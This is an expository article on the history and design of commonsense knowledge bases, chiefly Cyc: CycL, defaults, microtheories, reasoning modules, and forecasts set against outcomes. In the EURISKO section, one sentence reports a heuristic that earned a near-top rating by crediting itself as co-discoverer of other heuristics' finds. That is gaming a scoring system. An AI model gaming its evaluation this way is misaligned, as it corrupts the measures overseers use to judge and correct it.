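# Why commonsense knowledge bases have not produced open-world competence

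## Common sense, knowledge bases and the open world

Commonsense knowledge bases store statements about everyday life, such as that dropped cups fall and that people sleep at night, in a form that a program can search and draw conclusions from. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have pursued the idea since the 1950s, and the longest-running attempt, Cyc, began in 1984. Researchers hoped that a machine with enough of these statements would cope with ordinary surprises the way people do, but this has not happened. In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, the computer scientists Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque (2021) reviewed the work and found no robust system that regularly shows common sense.

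The best-known illustration in the book *Machines like Us* (2022) is a self-driving car on its way to pick up groceries. The car drives better than its owner, but when it comes to a traffic light stuck on red, it stops and stays there indefinitely.

The car has driven correctly. It recognized the red light and waited, which is the right thing to do on almost every other day. But what it should do now depends on why the light hasn't changed, and lane-keeping and obstacle avoidance have no bearing on that. Henry Kautz (2023), in a review of *Machines Like Us*, retells the scene after five minutes have passed and offers two possible explanations. If the signal is broken, the driver can make a U-turn, go down a block and cross at the next intersection. If it is the Fourth of July and a marching band is approaching, the street is probably closed for a parade, and the driver needs a route that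 avoids crossing it, or a different store. A person effortlessly uses the date and the music as clues, along with the knowledge that the trip is for groceries and that another shop also sells them.

### Common sense, knowledge and expertise

Brachman and Levesque define common sense as the ability to use ordinary experiential knowledge effectively to reach ordinary practical goals. The word "ability" is important because someone might know enough obvious facts, such as whether a wheelbarrow outweighs a grizzly bear, to win a quiz and still lack common sense. We want a person with common sense to act reasonably or to interpret something odd in a reasonable way.

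Commonsense knowledge is what nearly everyone knows and rarely says. Douglas Lenat, who started Cyc, liked the example "You have to be awake to eat." Saying such things aloud would confuse or insult the listener, and textbooks leave them out. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) described commonsense knowledge in *CYC* as what an encyclopedia's writers assume their readers already know, such as the fact that an object can't be in two places at once.

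The boundary between commonsense knowledge and the kind people look up is blurry. Do, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* and found that the most telling features were whether a person can get the knowledge from their own experience and whether it is only a mutual belief. They judged that about 27 percent of the questions sampled from one widely used test of machine common sense, and 56 percent of those from another, called for looked-up knowledge, such as the relative size of electrons and mesons. The boundary also shifts with culture. In the Institute for Experiential AI's *Giving AI Some Common Sense* (2024), Brachman doubted that any single body of beliefs is definitive, though he suspected that most people share a core.

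Commonsense reasoning means drawing conclusions from such knowledge. For example, if a tall person is holding a very small one and they are father and son, we can infer that the tall one is the father. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, warned in *What is Common Sense?*, part of a 1984 lecture, that knowledge and reasoning can't be firmly separated, since one programmer may build in as a method what another writes down as a fact.

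Expertise, unlike common sense, is deep knowledge of a restricted field, and most people don't have it. In another part of the lecture, *Common Sense Knowledge*, McCarthy used the glass of water on his podium as an example. If he knocked it off, everyone in the room would know that the glass would break and the water would spill within a fraction of a second, and that nobody ten feet away would get wet. A specialist in fluid dynamics has equations for the flow of the water, but the audience could not have used them. They lacked the input data, most of them didn't know the equations, and they could not have solved them in time to jump out of the way.

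Some researchers define common sense more narrowly than Brachman and Levesque do. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, begins the textbook chapter *Automating Common Sense* by applying the term to the knowledge every schoolchild has and the methods for making obvious inferences from it. A big enough store of facts with a good enough reasoning program would have common sense by Davis's definition, but it might not by Brachman and Levesque's if its conclusions never affected what a machine did.

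### The advice taker

The idea of writing common sense down in logic goes back to *Programs with Common Sense*, a paper McCarthy presented in November 1958 at a symposium of Britain's National Physical Laboratory. The paper proposed a program called the advice taker. Programmers ordinarily tell a machine what to do step by step, while people mostly instruct each other by describing the situation, briefly saying what they want, and relying on the listener to work out the rest. McCarthy wanted a machine that could take instruction the way people do, so that anyone could improve its behavior by telling it something, without knowing how it worked inside. He defined a program as having common sense if it automatically deduces a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences from what it is told and what it already knows.

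The worked example is a trip to the airport. McCarthy is at his desk, written as at(I, desk). The desk and the car are at home, and home and the airport are in the same county. Another premise makes "at" transitive, so if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z. Two rules cover travel. One can walk between any two spots in a walkable place, and drive between any two spots in a drivable place if one is at the car. Home is walkable and the county is drivable. The goal is one more sentence, want(at(I, airport)).

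The program is supposed to derive from these and a few general premises about actions and their results, 16 premises in all, that he can walk to the car, that he can then drive to the airport, and that doing one after the other gets him what he wants. The last line of the deduction is do(go(desk, car, walking)), and the machine acts on it.

McCarthy had not yet written the program, but he acknowledged that its deduction routine would be simple and that any intelligence would have to be in the procedures that chose which premises to give it. Running the routine on everything the machine knew would take too long. In the *Discussion of the Paper*, the philosopher and logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said that the talk belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas" and challenged McCarthy on the choice of premises. He asked how the machine would pick out the facts it needed from the countless millions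 in memory, and why it should conclude that he must walk to his car when a taxi might be cheaper or he might cancel the flight. McCarthy granted that the model would have to become more complex before it could handle practical problems, but he maintained that the small example already contained all the conceptual difficulties and that scaling up would be easy once someone had solved them.

### A drinking glass in a knowledge base

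McCarthy's premises and deduction routine have modern names. A knowledge base is a store of statements in a form that a program can search and draw conclusions from. Each statement is an assertion, and it may be a fact about one thing or a rule about many. The program that derives conclusions from the assertions is the inference engine. A very small knowledge base about a drinking glass might hold four assertions:

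- Glass-7 is a drinking glass.
- Every drinking glass is a container.
- A container normally keeps in the liquid that someone pours into it.
- A cracked container leaks.

These depend on an ontology, the system of categories and relations in which the knowledge base states its assertions. Here it includes drinking glasses, containers, liquids, pouring, and the relation of being a kind of something. McCarthy tested a program's ontology by asking what the program can have information about. If our ontology had no way to express cracks, nobody could tell the program that Glass-7 was cracked.

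The inference engine can work out where water will be after someone pours it into Glass-7. It finds that Glass-7 is a drinking glass and that drinking glasses are containers, so Glass-7 is a container. It then applies what is true of the category to its member, a step that Davis and Marcus (2015) call inheritance in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*. Containers normally keep liquid in, so the engine concludes that the water will be in the glass.

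The word "normally" makes the third assertion a default rule, one that holds unless something is known against it. If we add a fifth assertion, that Glass-7 is cracked, the engine has to withdraw its conclusion. Classical logic doesn't allow this, because adding premises can yield new theorems but never remove one. In everyday reasoning, though, people constantly withdraw conclusions. McCarthy's example, in the part of the lecture called *Common Sense Reasoning*, was asking a friend for a ride. You plan to ask because you know the friend has a car. You drop the plan when you hear that the car is being fixed, then return to it when you hear that the car will be ready in half an hour. From the mid-1970s, researchers developed formal systems that can retract conclusions in this way.

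Storing facts separately from the procedures that use them lets one fact serve many purposes. For example, objects often make a noise when they collide, so a glass set down on a stone counter clinks. Someone who knows this can tap the glass to get a room's attention, put it down gently while a child sleeps, or work out what a sound in the kitchen was. An instruction such as "if the child is asleep, lower the glass slowly" covers only one of these uses.

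However, the inference engine has no purposes of its own. Brachman and Levesque compare it to a calculator, because the user enters some facts, presses a button and gets conclusions, and only the user knows why they are wanted. They argue that fragments of knowledge used this way do not amount to common sense.

### Brittleness

The practical case for commonsense knowledge bases came from expert systems, programs that reproduced a specialist's judgment in a narrow field, usually with a few hundred if-then rules. By the late 1980s there were thousands of them, in medicine, geology, manufacturing and finance. Many worked very well inside their field but failed badly just outside it, often without any sign of failure, a problem researchers called brittleness.

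MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis, asked about symptoms and laboratory results and recommended antibiotics. It scored about as well as experts working under the same conditions. But its ontology contained only bacteria, symptoms, tests and treatments, and had no concept of death. McCarthy's *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) reports that when a user told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then.

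*On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) describes a program for diagnosing skin diseases that is given a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body and concludes that the car has measles. This case is hypothetical, unlike MYCIN's cholera advice, but such an error could easily happen. The program has slots for age and spots, which the car's age and rust can fill, and no assertion restricts diseases to living things, because no doctor would have thought to mention that when the programmers collected the rules.

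Lenat and Feigenbaum described an expert system's competence as a high plateau with a sheer drop at the edge, since the system performs well within its specialty but fails abruptly outside it. People also have limits, but their competence is broader and declines more gradually because they can fall back on weaker, more general knowledge. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can use general knowledge of electronics, then try what usually helps with electrical devices, such as switching them off and on, and finally what sometimes helps with any machine, such as hitting it. Cyc was Lenat's attempt to supply this more general knowledge.

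Some programs may not need common sense of their own. In the discussion after his lecture, McCarthy pointed out that chess programs managed without any, and that the physician using MYCIN was supposed to provide it. A doctor reading the cholera advice would know to treat the dehydration, but the grocery car has no driver to supply the common sense it lacks.

### Open-world competence

The car lacks open-world competence, the ability to act sensibly when something happens that its designers did not foresee. This is different from the open-world assumption in logic, which treats a statement missing from a knowledge base as unknown, whereas the closed-world assumption treats it as false. If our knowledge base contains no assertion that Glass-7 is cracked, a program using the closed-world assumption infers that the glass is not cracked, while one using the open-world assumption draws no conclusion.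 Both assumptions are conventions for interpreting a list of statements, so a program can follow either one correctly and still fail to respond sensibly when the glass breaks in somebody's hand.

Davis and Marcus describe a case that would require open-world competence. A guest at a party asks a robot waiter for wine, and the robot picks up a glass that turns out to be broken, or to have a dead cockroach at the bottom. The robot should not pour the wine. But if its builders had thought of cockroaches and written a check for them, its refusal would be evidence of their foresight and would tell us little about what it would do with a glass full of candle wax. So a fair test needs an event for which nobody prepared the system. A supply of such events is hard to maintain, since engineers can prepare for any example once it becomes famous, including the stuck traffic light.

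Unforeseen events are not hard to find. In TechTarget's *How common is commonsense AI?*, Brachman passes on Levesque's example of a squirrel at the roadside holding a thimble. Hardly anyone will ever see this, and anyone who did would smile and keep driving. Ignoring an unforeseen event is often the sensible response, and a car that braked for every novelty would be as useless as one that noticed none. The response also doesn't have to be the best one available, only roughly what an ordinary person would manage. People with plenty of common sense still make mistakes, and TechTarget's *The need for common sense in AI systems* points out that subway stations need signs telling passengers not to try to retrieve something they have dropped on the track.

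Help also has to arrive in time to be useful. In December 2025 a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic signals across the city. The robotaxi company Waymo had prepared its cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops, and according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. But the cars occasionally asked for confirmation before going ahead. This arrangement had worked in smaller outages, but this time a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long for a reply that they added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) included a photograph of one stalled car blocking traffic.

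## How Cyc stores common sense and reasons with it

Lenat started Cyc at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and the company Cycorp later took it over. Cyc consists of a knowledge base, almost all of it written by hand, and the programs that reason from it. Lenat (1995), in *A Large-Scale Investment in Knowledge Infrastructure*, suggested thinking of it as an expert system whose field is all everyday objects and actions. Its assertions include that people can usually see each other's noses but not each other's hearts, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. By 2023 it held tens of millions of assertions. Cyc is proprietary, so most of what outsiders know about its workings comes from the people who built it. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata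 with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls it a closed system and suggests that this may be why its approach never spread through AI research.

### CycL

Cyc's first notation gave each thing a record with named slots. The record for George W. Bush could have a slot called likesAsFriend that contained Vladimir Putin. Slots work for statements that link two things, but not for "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", which links three. According to *Common Sense Reasoning – From Cyc to Intelligent Assistant* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006), slots also could not express "All mammals have legs" or what somebody believes or wants.

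By the late 1980s the team had replaced the slots with CycL, a language that extends first-order logic. First-order logic has "and", "or", "not" and "if", along with variables for making statements about all things or at least one thing. CycL adds ways to state beliefs and wishes and to make assertions about other assertions, such as who entered a rule and when.

A CycL assertion is a list in parentheses with the relation in front. Two of the assertions about the drinking glass would look like this (the names are only illustrative):

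```
(isa Glass-7 DrinkingGlass)
(genls DrinkingGlass Container)
```

Glass-7, DrinkingGlass and Container are terms, the names of the things that Cyc can have assertions about. The relation isa states membership, so Glass-7 is one of the drinking glasses. The relation genls states that one category falls inside another, so every drinking glass is a container. A rule connects the two relations, and it is the formal version of inheritance:

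```
(implies
  (and (genls ?A ?B) (isa ?X ?A))
  (isa ?X ?B))
```

Words that begin with a question mark are variables. When ?X is Glass-7, ?A is DrinkingGlass and ?B is Container, the rule yields the conclusion that Glass-7 is a container.

Confusing isa with genls can lead to false conclusions. Glass-7 is a member of DrinkingGlass, and DrinkingGlass is a member of the category of collections, but Glass-7 is an object on a shelf, not a collection. Cyc therefore can't chain isa links to infer membership, though it can follow genls links through a dozen categories. For example, it gets from dogs to canines, mammals, animals and eventually things that are at least partly tangible.

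Much of Cyc's common sense is in restrictions on what a relation can connect. *An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc* (Matuszek, Cabral and colleagues, 2006) uses the example of biologicalMother, which links an animal to the female animal that gave birth to it. Separate assertions require an animal in the first place and a female animal in the second, and rule out anything being its own mother. Cyc can therefore reject the claim that Julia gave birth to a prime number, because a number is not an animal. The same restriction covers other kinds of non-animal, so nobody has to write a rule for each. A similar restriction on what can have a disease would have kept the skin program from diagnosing the rusty car with measles.

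Cyc's developers try to state each piece of knowledge as generally as they can. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how they find this knowledge by reading ordinary text and noticing what its writer took for granted. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", the reader knows that "its" refers to the horse. If "head" is replaced with "roof", "its" refers to the barn. The developer therefore needs to record that horses have heads and barns don't, and then looks for a broader rule, perhaps that animals have heads. Similarly, "Different horses don't share a leg" can become "different physical objects don't share physical parts". That rule can't be made much more general, because different objects often share an owner or a country of origin.

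One general rule can replace a very large number of specific assertions. Distinguishing each of the 10,000 most common types of living thing from every other, such as a moose from a mouse, would take on the order of a hundred million assertions. Cyc's developers instead used the biological classification of species and added one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one lies inside the other. Likewise, a general rule about people made it unnecessary to enter how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmother had.

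### Defaults and competing arguments

Most of these rules are defaults, so CycL has five truth values instead of classical logic's two. An assertion can be monotonically true, default true, unknown, default false or monotonically false. "Monotonically" means that no further information can overturn the value, as with "all dogs are mammals". "Dogs have four legs" is only default true, so an assertion that a particular dog has three can override it.

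Cyc originally gave each assertion a number for how certain it was. An author could enter 0.99982 for the chance that you can see someone's nose but not their heart, but nobody knows the actual figure, only that it is high. Lenat objected that any two numbers can be compared, so once dozens of people had made up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, differences in the fourth or fifth decimal place would determine which rule took precedence. The team dropped the numbers, except where real statistics existed, and used defaults together with explicit statements that one assertion is less likely than another.

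When Cyc reasons with defaults, it can often find arguments both for and against the same answer. It collects the arguments on each side and uses further rules to choose between them. An argument from a rule without exceptions beats one from a default, and a more specific argument beats a more general one. Suppose Fred is a Spaniard who lives in the Basque city of Vitoria, and suppose, contrary to fact, that most people there speak Basque at home. Fred's nationality is an argument that he speaks Spanish at home, but his city is a more specific argument that he speaks Basque, so Cyc concludes that he speaks Basque. Cycorp explains in *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) that when Cyc can't rank strong arguments on both sides, it accepts neither the statement nor its denial.

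### Events as objects

"John gave Mary a book" looks like a relation between John, Mary and a book, and one could write it that way:

```
(gave John Mary Book-12)
```

The trouble starts when somebody wants to add that he gave it to her on her birthday, in the kitchen, wrapped in newspaper, because he had lost her own copy. The relation has three places, and all of them are full. A version with a fourth place for the date would be a different relation, and rules written for the old one would not apply to it. It makes more sense to give the event a name of its own:

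```
(isa Giving-1 GivingEvent)
(giver Giving-1 John)
(recipient Giving-1 Mary)
(objectGiven Giving-1 Book-12)
```

Each new detail is now one more assertion about Giving-1, and the earlier ones don't have to change. Other events can refer to it too, with the lost copy as its cause and Mary's thank-you note as its effect. CycL permits both styles. *Representing Thematic Roles* gives a bare relation, (stab Brutus Caesar), and a version in which Stabbing1 is an event with Brutus as the performer and Caesar as the victim. Even a short sentence like "Bill Clinton sleeps" can become a statement that there is a sleeping event and Clinton is the one doing it.

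Matuszek and colleagues show how far this can go with Martin Luther's burning of a papal bull, a decree from the pope, in Wittenberg on December 10, 1520. They enter the occasion as a social gathering, which implies that it was an event and that people attended, and they add that at least 40 university students were there. They treat the fire as a separate event within the gathering. Another event caused the fire, such as Luther's holding a match to the paper or throwing it into the flames, but they leave it unnamed because they have nothing else to say about it. They also distinguish the sheet of paper from the text written on it. Otherwise Cyc would infer that Luther had destroyed the decree itself, when he had burned only a copy.

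This flexibility means that simple conclusions take more steps to reach. The inference engine needs a rule about what giving does to answer whether Mary has the book, and the four assertions above don't contain one. Someone must also have decided that this was giving and not lending.

### Microtheories

A large knowledge base will eventually contradict itself. Panton and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks who Dracula is. The father answers that he's a vampire, but when the child asks whether vampires really exist, he says no. His answers are consistent because the first is about a story and the second is about the real world. But if both went into one pool of assertions, the engine could derive that a vampire exists and that none does. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so the engine could then derive unrelated claims, such as that Glass-7 leaks.

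Cyc handles conflicting assertions by placing each assertion in one or more microtheories, which are bundles of assertions that share assumptions. Assertions must be consistent within a microtheory but can contradict those in other microtheories. For example, the assertion that vampires exist belongs in a microtheory about fiction, and the assertion that they don't exist belongs in one about the real world. Cycorp compares this to the way people treat the ground as flat in everyday life although they know the Earth is round. Neighboring microtheories mostly agree, and when a chain of reasoning reaches distant ones and runs into a contradiction, Cyc stops reasoning in that direction.

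Microtheories also save repetition. For example, NormalPhysicalConditionsMt contains the assertion that fluorine is a gas. The assumption that temperature and pressure are in the normal range for the Earth's surface applies to the whole microtheory, so Cyc's developers don't have to repeat it in every assertion. Cyc's early assertions went into one common pool, and developers had to word each one to depend on context as little as possible. They introduced microtheories only after the knowledge base already had a large number of assertions, according to *Microtheories*, a review of Cyc's design.

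By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named microtheories, covering places, periods, cultures, activities and people's beliefs. There would be many more if CycL didn't have functions that build new ones from existing ones, for example by combining two. An author has to put each assertion in the right microtheory, and the engine has to consult the right ones to answer a question. If it consults too few, it lacks a premise it needs, while consulting too many gives it more to search and more contradictions to encounter. Panton and colleagues write that for certain problems Cyc "knows, or is told" which microtheories to consult, which means that a person sometimes makes the selection.

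Combining assertions from different microtheories can produce false conclusions. Suppose a microtheory about a trip through London contains the assertion that Ana is driving, and one about American traffic contains the rule that drivers keep to the right. Together, these would imply that Ana keeps to the right, which is wrong in London. With 10,000 microtheories there are about 50 million pairs, far too many to write instructions for each. Cyc instead has general rules about where a conclusion holds when its premises come from different microtheories. When it brings an assertion into a new microtheory, it has to include any assumptions from the original that the new one doesn't share. For example, the assertion that you can see people's noses assumes that there is enough light, so Cyc shouldn't bring it into a microtheory about total darkness without that condition.

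### Expressiveness, speed and completeness

In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Cyc and the Quest to Solve Common Sense Reasoning in AI*, Lenat separated the problem of getting a machine to draw the conclusions people draw from the problem of getting it to do so quickly enough. He credited philosophers of a century ago and earlier with solving the first by developing formal logic, which lets a mechanical procedure derive everything that follows from a set of statements, but making this fast enough was much harder.

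Restricting the language is an easy way to make reasoning faster. Many systems store only statements that link two things, such as the Eiffel Tower and its height, which a computer can search quickly. But Lenat and Marcus point to sentences such as "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother". Although they have the same grammar, all Swedes share one king but not one mother. Logic marks the difference by the order of "every" and "some". The first sentence means that there is some king who is the king of every Swede, and the second means that for every Swede there is some mother. A language that only links two things lacks those words, so it can't express the difference. It also can't handle a sentence about what one government hopes that another believes.

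Another option is to give up completeness. An inference engine is complete if it can find every conclusion that follows from its assertions. Even in first-order logic, no program can decide in every case whether a conclusion follows, so a search for a proof may never end if the conclusion doesn't follow. In a knowledge base as large as Cyc's, such a search is also too slow to be practical, because a single step of reasoning from what Cyc already contains could yield tens of billions of new conclusions. Lenat wrote in 1995 that the project had eventually given up completeness to gain expressiveness and efficiency.

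Cyc stores its knowledge at two levels. Its developers read and write CycL at the "epistemological level", where each assertion is a sentence of logic. The "heuristic level" stores the same content in whatever forms a program can use fastest, and specialized reasoning modules work on those forms. Cyc had 20 such modules in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

Some modules are very general. One handles transitive relations, such as being located in something. To determine whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general theorem prover would have to work through a long chain of places. The module computes and stores the whole chain in advance, so it can look up the answer in one step. It does the same for the chain of categories from dogs to partly tangible things. Another module solves sets of linear equations, and narrower ones apply the quadratic formula or balance chemical equations.

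When Cyc receives a question, every module that might help signals this, and Cyc picks one or two to run. If a module needs the answer to a smaller question first, Cyc sends that question to all the modules in the same way. Each result becomes available to the other modules, and the process repeats until there is an answer or time runs out. A module estimates its running time, and Cyc interrupts it if it runs over. Cycorp says about 90 percent of the running time goes to modules working on the problem. Another 9 percent goes to rules for deciding whether to change tactics, such as trying to disprove a statement instead of proving it, and 1 percent to rules for deciding whether to adopt a whole new strategy.

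For decades Cyc also had a general theorem prover, which in principle could work on any question that the modules couldn't answer. In a footnote to the 2023 paper, Lenat wrote that the team noticed that over a million queries in a row that reached the prover had timed out. When they looked further back, they found that this had been happening for decades. About ten years before he wrote the note, they "quietly" switched the prover off. The only effect he reported was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

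Switching it off did little harm in practice, but it shows how much Cyc depends on its modules. When Cyc gets the right answers too slowly in a new application, the team shows its chain of reasoning to people who do the task quickly and asks how they avoid so many steps. Their explanation often becomes a new module. This is sensible engineering, and Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc can produce arguments a hundred steps long in seconds. But it means that people have to supply methods as well as facts, and an unforeseen kind of problem may have no suitable module. Cycorp goes too far when it promises that Cyc will draw any conclusion that a person would draw from the same statements. If Cyc finds no argument for a claim, the claim may be false or unknown, or it may follow from assertions Cyc already holds, but no module derived it in time.

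### From question to answer

The fullest published example of the reasoning is a small family scene from Lenat and Marcus. A person sees their daughter take her first step, and the question is whether that person is smiling. The example uses seven assertions:

- **A0.** Person *p* has a daughter *d*. In event *e*, which *p* sees, *d* is walking, and *d* did not walk in any event that began earlier.
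- **A1.** People love their children.
- **A2.** Learning that someone you love has achieved something significant makes you happy.
- **A3.** People smile when something makes them happy.
- **A4.** For a person, taking a first step is a significant achievement.
- **A5.** Anyone who sees an event knows who is acting in it and what they are doing.
- **A6.** A person's daughter is one of that person's children.

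A0 describes the situation and the others are common sense. In a form close to CycL, A1 looks like this:

```
(implies
  (and (isa ?X Person) (parent ?X ?Y))
  (loves ?X ?Y))
```

The method is to assume the opposite of what one wants to show and look for a contradiction. So the engine adds a temporary assertion, N, that *p* is not smiling during *e*. Lenat and Marcus spell out the first steps and leave the remaining half dozen or so to the reader. With the gaps filled in, the argument runs roughly as follows:

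1. From A6 and A1, people love their daughters. With A0, *p* loves *d*.
2. From A5 and A0, *p* knows that *d* is walking.
3. From A4 and A0, this walk is a significant achievement by *d*.
4. From A2 and the results so far, *p* is happy.
5. From A3, *p* is smiling.
6. This contradicts N, so the engine rejects N and answers yes.

If someone asks why, the engine can print the chain of assertions behind its answer. This is a strength because a reader who disagrees can point to the exact assertion that is wrong. Nobody had to enter anything about parents smiling at a child's first steps, since the engine combined general statements that would apply equally to a son's graduation.

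The chain is an argument rather than a proof because the commonsense assertions hold only by default, with exceptions such as parents who cry. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that errors can build up in a long chain of steps that are each only usually true. If each of a hundred independent steps held 99 percent of the time, all hundred would hold at once only about 37 percent of the time.

Step 4 also has a gap, at least in the English version. A2 requires *p* to have learned of an achievement, but A5 establishes only that *p* knows who is walking, not that *p* knows this is the first time. A parent who wrongly believed that the girl had walked at her grandmother's last week might hardly react. A4 also applies only to people, and A0 does not specify that *d* is a person. A restriction on what the relation "daughter" can connect could establish that *d* is a person, but the parent's knowledge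 would need a separate assertion.

Now suppose that the parent is at work and the grandmother calls to say that the girl has just taken her first step. People would expect the parent to smile. But *p* no longer sees *e*, so A5 doesn't apply, the argument stops at step 2, and the engine leaves the answer unknown. The missing assertion is that people learn of an event when someone they trust tells them about it. The question would also have to be about a smile during the phone call rather than during the walk.

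A worse case would be a parent who is in the room when the girl's first step takes her toward the top of an open staircase. A0 to A6 would still be in place, so the engine would go through the same steps and conclude that the parent is smiling. It would also need an assertion that seeing someone you love in danger frightens you, and a reason to prefer that argument to the one that ends in a smile. A reader could not tell from the printed chain that anything was missing. Cyc may well contain both assertions among its tens of millions, since Lenat and Marcus chose six to illustrate the method, not to cover every kind of first step.

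Before the engine could start, they had to choose the question and pick out the six commonsense assertions. A0 to A6 don't include a reason to ask the question, such as a photographer waiting to press the shutter. Cyc would also have to find the six assertions itself in its full knowledge base. The method they describe is close to that of the general theorem prover that Cyc no longer uses, so the modules in the working system would have to make these steps in some other way.

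Lenat and Marcus also translated the scene into logic themselves, which meant deciding that a "first step" is a walk with no earlier walk. Such translation is hard to automate. The Cyc team had GPT-3, an early large language model, translate into CycL a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The result amazed them at first glance, but then they noticed that it left out "you" and said the date had touched the object.

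## What forty years of Cyc produced

Lenat intended people to write Cyc's assertions only until Cyc had enough common sense to read and learn for itself. He had come to think this groundwork was unavoidable because two of his earlier programs had made discoveries for a while and then stopped.

The first was the Automated Mathematician (AM), Lenat's 1976 doctoral project at Stanford. Lenat gave it 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding something worth investigating. One heuristic, for instance, had AM try a slightly less restrictive version of a concept that had very few examples. AM scored its possible tasks by how promising they were and always ran the best one. It arrived at the natural numbers, the primes and Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes). Lenat watched the run and gave the concepts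 their familiar names.

Then AM drifted into trivial arithmetic and finally printed a warning that no task on its list scored above 200. Lenat worked out that each discovery drew on about two dozen heuristics, and that each heuristic contributed to about two dozen discoveries. A few hundred heuristics could therefore produce a few hundred discoveries, and AM couldn't make new heuristics.

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could create new heuristics. Its best-known success was winning a 1981 tournament for a space-battle game in which players designed fleets on a fixed budget. Its fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armored and loaded with small missiles, while most entrants brought about 20 large ships. Lenat gave himself 60 percent of the credit and the program 40 percent, because every morning he threw out bad heuristics from the night's run and added better ones. He once found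 a heuristic that had earned nearly the top rating by listing itself as a co-discoverer of whatever other heuristics found.

EURISKO also stalled, because its rules for making rules stopped working after a dozen or so uses. Lenat thought people don't get stuck like this because they know about so many other things. A doctor who has run out of ideas can think of an infection as an invasion and ask how an army would contain it, but a program can't do this without some knowledge of armies. Lenat and colleagues argued that the more we know, the more we can learn. They thought machine learning and language understanding had also failed to scale up for lack of such broad knowledge.

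### From the encyclopedia to what it leaves out

The 1985 plan for Cyc started from a one-volume desk encyclopedia of about 30,000 articles. A small group would first encode about 400 of them, chosen to be as different as possible. Anyone adding another article could then copy the most similar existing entry and change the details, so the entry for pewter would supply most of the one for Britannia metal. Using this method, 10 to 50 lightly trained people would add the remaining 99 percent between 1988 and 1993. The team estimated that this would take about 150 person-years at one paragraph per person per day. They expected that later in the 1990s other programs would connect to Cyc and companies would sell knowledge the way utilities sell electricity.

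The plan also set out what would count as failure. If the team couldn't get through the 400 sample articles within a few years, it would be "time to rethink the entire project." In the fall of 1985, an average article still needed dozens of new commonsense concepts. The team expected this to drop to about one new concept for every ten articles once they had entered the first few thousand.

The first article the Cyc team tried to encode was three sentences on coke, the hard, gray fuel that remains after coal is heated without air. Its color and composition were easy to enter. But the writer had left out a great deal, such as that half a piece of coke is still a piece of coke and that a fuel usually gets used up as it releases its energy. The writer also didn't explain why anyone would turn coal into coke, since readers know that people don't run an industrial process unless the product is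 worth more than the inputs. The team was surprised that understanding an article about fuel required knowledge of economics and human motives.

McCarthy gave the team another example: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Readers assume that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard the news. If Napoleon's barber had died that day, they wouldn't assume Wellington had heard about it. To account for the difference, the team had to enter knowledge about fame, the interest rivals take in each other, and why people like to be the first to share news. This led them to draw up a tree of human goals, with self-preservation and emotional well-being near the top.

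By 1990 encoding this unstated knowledge, once a by-product of encoding the encyclopedia, had become the project's main job. Lenat described the change as going from the black to the white, from the ink on the page to the space around it. This was sensible given what he wanted Cyc to do, but it left the team without a way to measure progress, because nobody has a list of what encyclopedias leave out. The encyclopedia had a fixed number of articles, and the team could count the new concepts each one required.

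### The knowledge pump

The expectation that hand entry would end was the part of the plan that survived. Lenat compared hand entry to priming a pump. In 1995 he described the problem as circular, because reading requires common sense but is also the obvious way to acquire it in bulk. For example, a program that reads "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence" needs common sense to tell who "they" are. He expected about a million handwritten axioms to break the circle, so that reading and machine learning could take over from the mid-1990s.

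Throughout his career, Lenat predicted when Cyc would succeed. In 1990 he said that soon after 2000 its knowledge would be as broad and deep as a person's. The philosopher Jack Copeland quotes this prediction in *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering* as a sign that Lenat had not appreciated how hard the problems were. The table compares the main forecasts with what followed. The sizes and costs come from the project itself or from press reports.

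| Date | Forecast | What followed | Size and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | The whole desk encyclopedia encoded by about 1993, for about 150 person-years of work | The team had switched to unstated knowledge by 1990 | About a year into the project |
| 1989–90 | The pump primed by 1995, and Cyc on every computer by about 2000 | People were still entering assertions by hand in 1995 | About 1 million assertions in the older notation |
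| 1995 | High hopes for reading and machine learning within ten years | In 2006, about half of the sentences that Cyc gathered automatically were correct | About 1 million axioms and 100 person-years |
| 2001 | 10 million assertions in 2002 with the public's help, and 100 million by 2007 | About 30 million by 2022 | About 1.5 million assertions, and $60 million by 2002 |
| 2015–16 | The pump 95 percent primed, and Cyc essentially done | In 2023 people still checked every assertion by hand | 15 million assertions in 2015; about 30 million, 2,000 person-years and $200 million by 2022 |

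The early and later counts are not comparable. Around 1990 the team rewrote the system and had to re-enter much of its knowledge in the new language. A few years later they cut the knowledge base to a quarter of its size by removing redundancies, according to a mailing-list message, *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine* (Finney, 2001). Even figures from the same year can differ. *Unofficial Cyc FAQ Version 2.0* (Whitten, 1996), mostly written in 1995, gives about 400,000 "significant" assertions, while Lenat's 1995 article gives about a million axioms.

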